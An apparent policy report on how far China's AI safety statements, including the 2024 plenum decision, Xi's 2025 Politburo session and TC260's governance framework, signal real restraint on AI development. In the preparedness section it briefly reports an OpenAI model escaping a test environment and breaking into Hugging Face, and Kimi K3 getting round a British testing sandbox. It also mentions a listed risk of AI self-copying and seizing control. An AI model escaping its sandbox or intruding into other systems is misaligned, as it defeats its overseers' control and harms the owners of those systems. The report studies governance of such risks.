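How much an observer can learn from a domestic campaign for a pledge depends on whether Beijing can undo the publicity later. Suppose, again for illustration, that an observer starts with a 30% belief that a state is restrained, and that 40% of restrained states and 10% of racing states would campaign for a pledge at home. Seeing the campaign raises the belief to 63%. If racing states expect to be able to censor discussion of the pledge afterwards, more of them will risk campaigning. If 30% of them do, the belief rises only to 36%.

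Censors can delete old articles about a pledge more easily than police can clear a street protest. They cannot erase everything, though, and *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion in international conflicts, cautions against exaggerating the state's influence over what citizens think. Beijing may also have other reasons for a publicity campaign. In *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs*, Chubb and Wang (2023) treat rival explanations of such campaigns as complementary. A campaign about AI safety could both prepare citizens for tighter control of online speech and impress foreigners.

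Foreign experts pay attention to Chinese public opinion. In the survey behind *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, American, British and Australian analysts were more likely than those in six Indo-Pacific countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve when the scenario included public opinion. But that attention gives Beijing a reason to stage public feeling. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that observers could read state-led outrage as either a credible signal or a bluff. A domestic campaign is most informative when it names a limit that citizens could remember and when censors let them discuss it.

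### The Party elite and the bureaucracy

Weeks expected the main threat to an autocrat to come from other members of the regime. They can remove a leader if they can plot without being caught and expect to keep their positions afterwards. In 1964, Soviet officials ousted Nikita Khrushchev with the help of a secret police that he did not personally control, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs.

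To test the argument, Weeks analysed 1,582 military disputes between 1946 and 1999, reasoning that a state is less likely to resist a threat it believes. After allowing for factors such as relative power and geography, Weeks estimated that targets resisted about 27% of challenges from democracies and about the same share from single-party states. They resisted 48% of challenges from personalist regimes, in which one leader controls appointments and the security services. These results support the theory only indirectly, because they measure how targets responded rather than what they believed. They also concern threats of force rather than promises.

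Li and Chen class China as a single-party state, which would put it in the more credible group, but Xi has moved it towards the less credible one. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi has since filled the Party's top body with allies and purged senior generals. Officials who owe their careers to Xi would risk a great deal by punishing him for a broken promise, so a pledge from Xi probably binds him less than the same pledge would have bound earlier, weaker leaders. In Li and Chen's survey, empty threats raised disapproval by 6 points among Party members and 11 among everyone else. The Party members surveyed were mostly ordinary members, but the result does not suggest that the Party is the stricter audience.

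Foreigners may overlook this. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans how the people of a hypothetical country would judge a leader who made an empty threat against the United States. The respondents expected approval to fall by 30 points for a dictator and 27 for an elected government, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they were guessing at what the dictator's subjects would think, and they were not asked whether those subjects could act on their disapproval.

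Xi's words have much more force over the officials below him. Once Xi adopts a phrase, Party documents repeat it, and ministries and provinces write it into their plans. Superiors then check what each office has done about it and influence who is promoted. If Xi has warned about a danger, an official who ignored it is easy to blame when something goes wrong. An official can have a strong personal reason to act on a phrase that Xi meant mainly for foreigners.

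Xi can still change the standard. In 2021 and 2022, local officials lost their posts when Covid-19 spread in their cities, because Xi had made "dynamic zero-Covid" national policy. Xi defended the policy at the Party congress in October 2022, but the government abandoned most of it that December, after street protests. Officials who had enforced lockdowns then had to justify reopening. Xi began a third term as president in March 2023.

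A leader can also replace a phrase, as Beijing did when it changed "peaceful rise" to "peaceful development", or keep the phrase and change its meaning. "Human control" of AI could come to mean Party control over models' output, and no official could safely object that Xi had once meant something else. An office that had hired inspectors would have staff and a budget to defend, which would slow such a change a little but would not penalize Xi for making it.

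### Foreign governments

Other governments do not need Xi's permission to punish China. They can refuse the next deal, and this matters more the longer they expect to go on dealing with each other. Let c be what their cooperation is worth to China each year, and δ the value China places on a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. If they would end cooperation for good after a breach, China keeps its promise as long as the one-off gain from breaking it, g, satisfies:

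g ≤ c × δ / (1 − δ)

With c at 3 and δ at 0.9, the lost cooperation is worth 27. China would keep a promise if it could gain 20 by breaking it, but not if it could gain 40. If China expected the AI contest to be settled in three years, after which nobody's cooperation mattered, it would lose only about 7 and would break the promise for a gain of 10.

A decisive prize makes g larger and may leave nobody able to retaliate, which is Patell and Guest's power-shift problem. They think even a dominant country would lose something by breaking its promise, because it may prefer admiration to ruling by force, but probably not enough to make the promise credible. For smaller prizes, the formula gives more reason to trust a promise. China would gain little by cheating on a pledge to report AI accidents, and the other side could stop sharing its own reports in response.

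Reputational punishment has limits even in ordinary diplomacy. Patell and Guest cite an experiment by Takei, who asked 1,515 American adults about a future military build-up by either China or Japan. Roughly half read about China. Within that group, people told that the build-up departed from China's earlier commitment to a peaceful rise were 18 percentage points less likely to believe its future commitments than people told only about the build-up. But they were not clearly less willing to work with the Chinese government. A loss of trust deters Beijing only if it changes what other governments do, and if Washington already expects China to cheat, it has less trust to lose.

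Not every foreign government would object to a breach. Many of the countries that Beijing courts through its AI diplomacy want cheap, capable models, and a secret Chinese training run might eventually give them better ones. The United States has the strongest motive to punish a breach, and it could impose a more tangible penalty than lost reputation. If Washington had relaxed its chip export controls in exchange for a limit on training, it could reimpose them. That would deter Beijing only while Chinese developers still needed American chips, and only if Washington discovered the breach in time.

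## The 2024 Third Plenum call for AI safety supervision and its follow-through

The Decision of July 2024 is an order to officials, so it should be fairly good evidence of the leadership's intentions. But the instruction on AI safety is only 12 characters long in a document of 60 articles, and its value as evidence depends largely on what officials were then required to do.

### The clause and its neighbours

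In the official English text of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), the Party undertakes to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". A bilingual edition, the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央關於進一步全面深化改革* (2024), gives the Chinese wording as 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish an AI *anquan* supervision system". Concordia AI noticed that the official translators chose "safety" here after using "security" in some earlier documents. Only foreign readers may have noticed a difference, since Chinese officials saw the same word as before, *anquan*, which can mean either.

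The clause is in the last sentence of Article 51, on public security, alongside cybersecurity. The rest of the article covers disasters and other emergencies, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. For these older hazards it calls for monitoring, early warning and ways to establish who was at fault. Governments supervise food and medicines to make them safe to consume, without aiming to reduce output. The clause's position therefore suggests that the leadership wanted to supervise AI while the industry grew, and does not suggest a limit on what developers may build.

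Article 8 lists AI among eight strategic industries that the state will promote, and it calls for a mechanism to increase funding for "industries of the future". Article 51 includes no funding commitment for supervising AI. Article 40, on cyberspace, also mentions generative AI, shortly after a passage on managing online public opinion. Because the drafters dealt with chatbots and online content there, they probably meant Article 51 to cover more than censorship.

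### How the Party explained the clause to officials

After the plenum, two publishing houses, one under the Party's propaganda department and one under its personnel department, compiled a study guide for officials. Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* translates parts of the guide, including its three reasons why China needs a system for supervising AI safety (question 97).

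One reason the guide gives is the speed of AI development, which could disrupt employment, law, social ethics, privacy and international norms. The guide repeats Xi's demand that AI be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but does not mention AI escaping human control. Another reason is the quality of economic growth. The guide comes closest to urging restraint here, telling officials to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to abandon growth that sacrifices safety. It recommends developing and governing at the same time, but does not say which should take priority when the two conflict.

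The remaining reason is that China needs such a system to participate in and lead global AI governance. The guide praises the Initiative and tells officials to oppose "walled gardens" in AI, a complaint about American technology controls. Positioning was therefore part of the purpose the Party gave its own officials. Those officials also read the passage on sacrificing safety, so it carries some weight as evidence of restraint.

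The guide's entry on AI ends with the reasons for supervision and has no numbered list of tasks for officials, unlike the entries on social credit and climate adaptation. The Party had apparently decided that it wanted AI supervision before deciding what that would involve.

### How a phrase becomes work

Article 57 makes Party committees at every level responsible for carrying out the Central Committee's decisions. Article 60 tells departments and regions to set tasks and timelines, choose a responsible department for each reform, and expect inspections of the major ones. Ministries can then put the task into their work plans and budgets, while the State Council and the legislature decide which parts need new laws. Everything in the Decision is due by 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic. The Diplomat put the number of measures at 300, so officials must divide attention and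 money among them.

How hard officials work to implement a phrase depends partly on the rank of the document it appears in, and few Chinese documents rank higher than a plenum decision. The Party group that runs the legislature's Standing Committee met to study the 2024 decision the day after the plenum, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024).

In the AI clause, the Central Committee tells officials to "establish" (建立) a safety supervision system, which requires them to create something. This is firmer than telling them to "strengthen" (加强) or "improve" (健全) a system, which they could do by doing more of what they already do. It is also firmer than Article 52, where the Central Committee only tells officials to "explore establishing" (探索建立) a unified national system of population management, which they could satisfy with a study or a trial.

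The call is weaker in other respects. The published text names no agency to do the work, sets no date earlier than 2029 and does not describe the supervision system. The Decision also names seven laws for the legislature to write or amend, and none of them is about AI. AI legislation was still possible. Shen Chunyao, who heads the Standing Committee's legislative office, said after the plenum that many other reforms would need legal changes, but added that the legislature could authorise trials first where China lacked practical experience.

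### Clear orders and deliberately vague ones

Vague Party language is sometimes just a matter of style and sometimes a method of government. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang tested this by using software to classify the wording of 4,923 central directives issued between 1978 and 2017. Ang calls a directive black if it clearly states what officials can or should do, red if it clearly states what they cannot do, and grey if it is ambiguous or explicitly invites experiments. About 23% were grey, 20% black and 14% red, and most of the rest dealt with administrative routine. So the central leadership's policy guidance to officials is clear more often than it is vague.

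In 2011, for example, a red directive capped China's annual water use at 670 billion cubic metres. The government divided the cap into quotas by region, industry and product, and judged officials on whether they stayed within their quotas. A comparable AI directive might cap the computing power used for training and give each province a share.

The AI clause is much closer to grey. It directs officials to build a system without specifying what the system must prevent or whom it must bind, and it contains nothing like the water cap. This classification is only approximate, because Ang classified whole documents rather than single clauses.

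A grey directive, which neither endorses nor bans a practice, can precede a clearer policy. In 1979 the State Council issued one on businesses owned by rural communities, telling local governments to find solutions that suited local conditions. The businesses did well, and in 1984 a black directive endorsed them, after which their number jumped. A vague call for AI supervision could similarly be the first stage of a stricter policy.

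Ang found that 59% of directives on new industries, including AI, were grey, the highest share in any field. Red directives were most common in public security, at 28%. AI supervision belongs to both fields, and in 2024 the Party wrote about it vaguely, as it usually does about new industries. The vagueness may have been deliberate, to leave room for experiments, or the drafters may have failed to agree on anything more precise. Oxfam's *How Beijing Commands* reports that the share of grey directives peaked in 2015, during Xi's rule, so his personal power does not make deliberate vagueness unlikely.

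### What became of the 2013 reforms

The Third Plenum of 2013 is a precedent for judging whether the Party will carry out what it wrote in 2024. It was Xi's first Third Plenum as leader. It produced a similar document, also with 60 articles, and set a deadline of 2020. At the end of 2020, the government reported that various bodies had launched 2,485 reform programmes and "generally" finished the work on schedule. The 2024 Decision also says that the Party accomplished the tasks overall.

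Independent assessments are much less favourable. The Atlantic Council's *China Pathfinder* (2023), written with Rhodium Group, found that most of the 2013 decisions were still to be implemented almost ten years later. It gives no exact share, but it is the closest thing to an independent tally. Asia Society's *This Quarter's Summary* (2021), the last report of a project that followed the economic reforms for five years, concluded that Beijing had generally halted them when they led to instability, "which is most of the time".

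An exact percentage of reforms completed would be hard to interpret, because it depends on how reforms are counted and what counts as done. The South China Morning Post's *How China’s reforms went from arms wide open to an ‘eternal theme’* (2024) refers to 336 tasks, while Parton (2023), in *Plateau China*, counts 380 items. China Focus' *Reform in 31 Flavors* describes early Chinese media reports that work had begun on 31 of the 60 reforms, often based only on the release of a new document. Parton cites a 2017 book by researchers at a think tank under China's planning agency, who found that officials had abolished many business regulations in name only and that local offices had received new powers without staff qualified to use them.

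Parton found that the Party had failed to carry out the underlying reforms in four areas: the state's treatment of private business, state-owned companies, public finance, and the rules on household registration and rural land that limit where people can settle. Beijing also made little progress in letting money move freely across its borders. In some areas policy went backwards. The South China Morning Post reports that state-owned companies' share of the market value of China's 100 largest listed firms rose from 31.2% to 50% between 2021 and 2023. Camille Boullenois of Rhodium Group told the newspaper that state companies and local governments had an incentive to slow reform. Yang Weimin, a former economic official quoted in the Council on Geostrategy's *China's 2024 Third Plenum* (2024), said that some reforms were so controversial that they had no implementation plans.

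Xi did carry out other reforms. He reorganised the military command, replaced most commanders with trusted officers, cracked down on corruption and relaxed the one-child policy. The military changes and the crackdown on corruption strengthened the centre's control, while the stalled reforms mostly required state companies, local governments or the Party to give up money or power.

An AI supervision system that gives the CAC more authority to inspect and test models would resemble the reforms that succeeded. One that stops companies from training more capable models would resemble the reforms that stalled, because it would take revenue and prestige from an industry that officials are instructed to promote under Article 8. The comparison is imperfect because the independent trackers mainly assessed market reforms, which may be harder than safety regulation. Beijing is fairly likely to announce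 by 2029 that it has established an AI safety supervision system, but the announcement would be weak evidence that the system restrains anyone.

### From July 2024 to December 2026

The first visible steps came quickly. Shanghai's government set up an AI safety laboratory in July 2024 and Beijing's set one up in September, according to Concordia AI. TC260 also released the Framework that September, and the China Media Project treated it as an early indication of what the supervision system might look like. The system's overall design took longer. In January 2025, six months after the plenum, Zhang and Li of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, were still proposing its aims, structure and tools in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*.

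A general AI law, the most obvious way to establish such a system, seemed to become less likely. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023) translates a draft that Chinese scholars had written by August 2023, and in May 2024 the State Council's legislative plan described an official AI law as "under preparation". But in July, the month of the plenum, an official in the legislature signalled that China would move gradually, by applying existing rules flexibly or passing minor legislation. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed an AI law and included only a pledge to advance legislation on AI's "healthy development". The China Media Project describes the approach as making "small incisions" with standards and guidelines, which regulators can revise more easily than a single large law.

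The legislature made one such narrow change in October 2025, when it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, translates the new Article 20 and a commentary by the law scholar Zou Xuegeng. In the article's first paragraph, the state undertakes to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, and promote the use of AI. Most of these measures concern AI development, and the paragraph imposes no duties on companies.

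Article 20 could still matter, because a regulator needs legal grounds to impose safety duties on AI developers and can now cite a statute that calls for supervision. Zou makes a more modest claim, that the article confirms in law a balance between development and security that earlier rules on synthetic media and generative AI had already adopted.

The Party returned to AI governance that same month in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划的建议* (2025) calls for better AI laws, policies and ethical norms, and lists AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capacity. It also calls for China to take the lead in applying AI across industry. As in 2024, the Party told officials to pursue both governance and development without ranking them.

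More than two years after the plenum, the government was still promising AI legislation. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the country would speed up that legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The agency steers industrial investment, so its support could give safety rules more weight against growth targets. Life-cycle standards could also be significant if they bring training under supervision, since many of China's existing requirements apply when a company offers a product to the public. But the standards might require only record-keeping during training.

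### How much the clause changed

Little of this clearly began with the clause. The registration system for chatbots dates from 2023, as does the scholars' draft law. The China Media Project traces the idea of the supervision system to the Initiative of October 2023, and TC260 said the Framework implemented the Initiative. TC260 released the Framework less than eight weeks after the plenum, which suggests work on it had already begun by then. The revision of the Cybersecurity Law was under way by 2022, when the CAC published draft amendments that mostly concerned penalties.

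There is some evidence on the other side. NPC Observer notes that Xi reportedly told the drafters to leave out measures that the central authorities had already ordered and were carrying out. If the drafters complied, the leadership must have regarded AI safety supervision as new. But NPC Observer found that they did not always comply, at least in the passages on the legislature.

The clause probably did more to raise the priority of existing work than to start new work. Article 20 is the best candidate for a real effect, because it was not in the 2022 draft amendments and its wording on safety supervision is similar to the Decision's. But the general AI law dropped off the State Council's list within a year, which suggests that the clause was not a strong order to build a supervision system. Such an order would have given ministries good reason to push the law forward.

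### The clause against the six questions

- **Issuer's rank.** Very high. The Central Committee can give orders to every ministry and provincial government that would have to act.
- **Intended reader.** Mainly Party officials, which makes the clause partly an index. The official English translation shows that the Party expected foreign readers as well, and The Diplomat describes Third Plenum messages as partly a signal to the world.
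- **Specificity.** Low. An official could satisfy the clause with a licensing system for powerful models or with a set of voluntary guidelines.
- **Cost to an insincere state.** Small. A China racing to lead in AI would also want supervision, to control content and make businesses comfortable buying AI. Zhang and Li even recommend it as a way to remove institutional obstacles and release new economic growth.
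- **Outside checkability.** Partial. Foreigners can read China's laws and standards, but they would struggle to find out whether an inspector had ever delayed a training run.
- **Follow-through.** Real but mild. By December 2026 it included a statutory basis for supervision and several non-binding documents, none of which limits how capable a model a company may train.

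## The April 2025 Politburo study session on AI

The Decision of July 2024 called for AI safety supervision without describing it. On 25 April 2025, Xi gave the Politburo more detail. He spoke of "unprecedented" risks and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of danger early and respond to emergencies. Specialists who read the official summary that week disagreed about whether it would change anything.

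### How a study session works

Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao began holding collective study sessions in 2002, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Sessions last about two hours, and an invited expert usually lectures for most of that time before the leader speaks. Under Xi the Politburo has held them roughly every six weeks, according to the translators' notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) describes AI as the only science and technology topic to get two sessions.

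Party staff choose the expert for each study session and shape the lecture to fit the leader's priorities, sometimes with three dress rehearsals. A professor who lectured in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months. ChinaTalk therefore sees the sessions as a way to settle and broadcast Xi's views rather than to form new ones. Policy sometimes follows a session. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain.

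Outsiders see only an article by Xinhua, the state news agency, that paraphrases Xi's speech in six paragraphs. They don't see the lecture or the discussion. The article is good evidence of what the leadership wanted people to read, but the Politburo may have discussed topics it omits. Its domestic readers included people well below the ministries. The Beijing Institute of Technology's monthly study guide, *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), put it third on a list of 12 required readings for staff and students.

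### What Xi told the Politburo

CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* prints the Chinese article beside an English translation. The table gives each paragraph's share of the Chinese characters in Xi's remarks.

| Paragraph | What Xi called for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Facing up to gaps, improving AI supervision, keeping the initiative | 25% |
| Research and chips | Breakthroughs in theory, high-end chips and basic software | 15% |
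| Industry and applications | Company-led innovation, computing infrastructure, shared data | 16% |
| Policy and talent | Tax, procurement and finance policy, AI education at every level | 16% |
| Risk | Laws and ethical norms, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | 13% |
| International cooperation | Help for developing countries, common rules and standards | 15% |

Xi began by admitting that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's translation lacks that sentence, which was his plainest statement that China was behind. He called for self-reliance, telling officials to concentrate on chips and software and to build an AI system that was "autonomous" and "controllable". The editors at DigiChina, a Stanford University project, explain that this phrase refers to independence from foreign suppliers. Xi used the same Chinese word for "controllable" (可控)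 in the paragraph on risk, where it describes AI itself.

The two paragraphs on industry and policy are about putting AI to use. In them, Xi listed China's advantages, including plentiful data and a huge market, and promised government support. These two paragraphs and the one on research are together almost four times as long as the paragraph on risk.

In the risk paragraph, Xi spoke of "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks, using a slightly different Chinese term for the risks (前所未遇) that literally means "never before encountered". He told officials to quickly write laws, policies and ethical norms, and to build a system of "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". He did not specify which harms he meant, so the passage could cover online unrest, cyberattacks, runaway AI or all of these. He also set no deadline and proposed no limit on what companies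 may build.

Xi ended with foreign policy, calling AI a potential "international public good" and offering to help countries in the Global South build up their technology. He wanted governments to agree on common rules and standards soon. ChinaTalk's contributor suspects the rules were partly meant to make Chinese AI easier to sell and adopt abroad.

### What had changed since 2018

The official topic of the April 2025 session was AI development and supervision, while the Politburo's earlier session on AI, on 31 October 2018, covered the state and trends of AI development. In 2018, Xi mentioned risk only in two sentences near the end of a long paragraph on public services. He asked officials to prevent "potential risks" and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018).

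Those two sentences take up 75 of about 1,230 words in the English version of the 2018 article, or 6%. The 2025 paragraph on risk takes up 74 of about 720 words in CSET's translation, or 10%. The share given to risk rose because Xinhua's 2025 article was shorter, while the passage stayed about the same length. These figures are approximate because different people translated the two texts.

The content changed more than the length. Risk got its own paragraph, the description of risks changed from "potential" to "unprecedented", and Xi named the safety systems he wanted. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, called this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document up to then. Xinhua's 2018 article doesn't mention international cooperation, which received slightly more space than risk in 2025.

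### How specialists read the session

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment was the most hopeful about safety in a forum of short comments that DigiChina published a few days after the session. He called the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulators to act soon. New rules would support his view if they cited the session and drafting began only after it.

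Singer also thought Xi borrowed the idea of a "global public good" from a 2024 statement that Chinese and foreign scientists signed in Venice. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks some influence is plausible but points out that the scientists used the term for AI safety, whereas Xi used it for AI itself. Xi's actual word was also "international", which Xinhua's English service translated as "global". The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Xi had adopted the scientists' concerns.

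Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They agreed that the word "unprecedented" suggested greater concern. But they doubted that the speech would speed things up much, because Xi had named no specific risk and standards bodies already had detailed work plans. If they are right, later safety measures would mostly come from projects already in progress.

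Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed even though the technology had changed so much. Xinhua's article does not mention generative AI, large language models or artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialises in computer vision, which Toner took as another sign that the newest models were not the Politburo's focus. She allowed that the Party might prefer not to discuss them in front of outsiders. Leaked notes or later speeches on frontier models could show which explanation is right.

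ChinaTalk's contributor drew a more encouraging conclusion from the choice of lecturers, because both Zheng and Gao Wen, who spoke in 2018, have warned about AI's dangers. But Gao's paper on the risks of AGI appeared in 2021, so it cannot explain why the Party chose him three years earlier, and the choice of lecturers is weak evidence either way.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who focused on chips, read Xi's call for self-reliance as a response to American technology controls and summed up the Politburo's attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China hoped to win by adopting AI widely rather than by racing to AGI. Triolo's reading would be more plausible if Beijing concentrated its computing power on a few companies training the largest models. The adoption targets that the State Council set for its "AI+" programme in August 2025 fit Loke's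 reading better.

*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. This gives Triolo's view some support, but a government can reject American terms without seeking supremacy.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute argued that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI if it is useful to the economy and has basic safety mechanisms. She started from Xi's call for a "paradigm shift", but Xi was referring to how scientists do research with AI's help. To connect the term with AGI, Costigan had to rely on looser uses of it in the *People's Daily*. A government plan that funded AGI by name and attached safety conditions would be much better evidence.

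Several of these readings could be true at once. The sharpest disagreement is between Singer, who expected the session to produce new action, and Wagner and Zhou, who mostly did not.

### What was already under way

The dates support Wagner and Zhou's view. They noted that China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines already described similar mechanisms. TC260 had also taken comments on a draft guide to handling emergencies in generative AI services from 18 to 31 December 2024, four months before Xi spoke, according to Digital Policy Alert. It adopted the final guide on 15 September 2025, almost five months after the session.

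Before the study session, the CPC Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which Xinhua published on 25 February 2025. Under the plan, local governments and departments must monitor a long list of hazards that ends with AI safety. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out that this puts AI beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and infer that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes.

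That inference is too strong, because the same list includes traffic conditions, food safety and unusual movements in financial markets. AI does not appear in the plan's definitions of the types of emergency, and nobody has an assigned role for a runaway model as such. An AI accident would have to count as something else, most likely a cybersecurity, data or information security incident, which the CAC would coordinate.

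So the session did not start this work. It may have hastened the guide, but nobody outside TC260 knows when the committee would otherwise have finished. More clearly, the session gave the work more political authority. Xi himself had now called for what had been a technical committee's project and one item on a monitoring list, and officials have strong reasons to repeat and act on his words. The February plan mentions AI only as something to monitor, while Xi also called for early warning and emergency response.

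Xi's wording reappeared almost unchanged in September 2026, when TC260 put "technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response" into the principles of Framework 3.0 and added that AI must always stay under human control.

### Emergency preparedness by December 2026

TC260's voluntary guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks them at four levels of severity. It advises companies to prepare, watch for warning signs, respond, and then recover and learn from what happened, the same four phases China already uses for floods and epidemics. It also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of what users type and what models produce. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) put content control in its headline but noted that the guide covers other risks too.

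In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's computer. China's national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Zhang and colleagues recount that the central authorities moved quickly to restrict it in state-owned companies and government agencies. The authorities can evidently act fast when a product threatens the state's own data, but they restricted certain users, not developers, and a government racing for the best AI would have had the same reason to do so.

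In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents, among the clearest new steps since the session. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and listed "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This counts somewhat in Singer's favour, although the spread of agents is at least as likely to have prompted the guidelines as a speech 13 months earlier.

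Two incidents that summer showed why preparation has to start before a product launch. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, got around a British government testing sandbox. In *从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道*, written after the OpenAI incident, the Xinhua reporter 孙 (2026) called for early warning and emergency response throughout AI development. 孙 also promoted China's open models, one of which Hugging Face had used to investigate the break-in.

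Chinese experts and officials say that much of the system is still missing. Zhang and colleagues find that the rules require safety assessments before release and reports of incidents, but do little to make developers prepare for catastrophes during research and development. They recommend that each developer decide in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, similarly wrote in 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026) that China needed to improve its methods for testing models during development and monitoring them after release, and to complete its system for reporting and handling incidents.

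The Ministry of Public Security was blunter on 6 December 2026, after inspecting registered AI models and services around the country. It found that most operators still focused their safety work on preventing unacceptable outputs, and had no verifiable control over how outputs and data were used. Some had bought security equipment and left it idle. The ministry reminded companies that registration is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. These findings are better evidence than another warning from a leader because they reflect poorly on China's own regulatory system. But the inspectors checked services on the market, not the training of new models.

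### The session against the six questions

- **Issuer's rank.** Very high. Xi and the Politburo can direct every body that would have to act, though a study session assigns fewer tasks than a plenum decision.
- **Intended reader.** Mainly officials and Party members. The paragraph on international cooperation and Xinhua's English version suggest that the leadership also had foreigners in mind.
- **Specificity.** Moderate. Xi named monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which is more than the Decision offered, but no particular danger, responsible office or deadline.
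- **Cost to an insincere state.** Small. A China racing to lead in AI would also want early warning of cyberattacks, data leaks and unrest. A power to halt dangerous training would cost it much more, and Xi did not ask for one.
- **Outside checkability.** Partial. Foreigners can read the emergency plan and summaries of inspections, but they cannot see the Politburo's discussion or tell how well companies and officials would handle a serious incident.
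- **Follow-through.** Real but incomplete. The emergency guide was in draft before the session, the agent guidelines came a year after it, and in December 2026 the police were still finding safety rules that existed only on paper.

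## The AI Safety Governance Framework and the standards built on it

In April 2025 Xi asked for a system to monitor AI risks but didn't say which ones. The Framework lists many. It is the most detailed of the four statements and comes from the lowest-ranking issuer, but the law already requires Chinese companies to follow some of its advice.

### Who wrote it

TC260 has published all three versions of the framework under the CAC's guidance. China's national computer emergency team organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the CAC announcement that Geopolitechs translated. For version 3.0, TC260 worked with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, Xinhua reported. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. Companies that would have to follow the advice therefore helped write it, which probably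 made it more practical and less demanding.

The CAC describes version 2.0 as a "technical document". Sheehan and Singer compare this non-binding guidance to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

In the principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls innovative AI development the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention the "starting point" (出发点) of governance. It also asks for equal emphasis on development and safety. An official deciding whether to delay a model could cite these principles for either choice, though the wording leans towards release.

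### How TC260 pairs risks with countermeasures

TC260 listed 26 risks in version 1.0. Half are inherent in the technology and include biased models, poisoned training data and insecure computing systems. The other half arise when people use AI and include fake content, leaked secrets and help for criminals. Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for AI's effects on society. SESEC gives job losses and pressure on energy supplies as examples.

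A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with one or more of 21 technical countermeasures, and with broader policies such as labelling rules. This method works well for ordinary faults. To prevent illegal data collection, for example, TC260 advises developers to follow data protection rules at every stage from collection to deletion.

The framework's countermeasures fit the largest risks badly. The last risk listed is that AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. The only technical countermeasure listed for it is "emergency management and control measures" for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure, and areas that affect public safety or health. That would not cover a model that copied itself out of a research laboratory. For upheaval in employment and the wider social order, TC260 repeated this measure and added the filtering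 of training data to prevent discrimination, which would not address job losses.

### Five grades of risk

In version 2.0, TC260 proposed grading AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. As a hypothetical example, a regulator might give the lowest grade to a chatbot that recommends films, and a much higher one to the same model if it advised doctors throughout a national hospital network. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt it.

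For a slowdown, it matters whether the grades would identify a dangerous model before the public could use it. Two of the three factors describe use, and TC260's planned national standard on grading concerns AI "application", according to the title SESEC gives. A company that trained a much stronger model and kept it for internal research could argue that the model scored highly only on intelligence.

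The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI came closer to setting a limit on capability in a voluntary framework they published in July 2025, which Zhang and colleagues describe. It has "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. TC260 still chose general grades when it released version 2.0 two months later, although a Chinese model for such limits was already available.

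### What changed between versions

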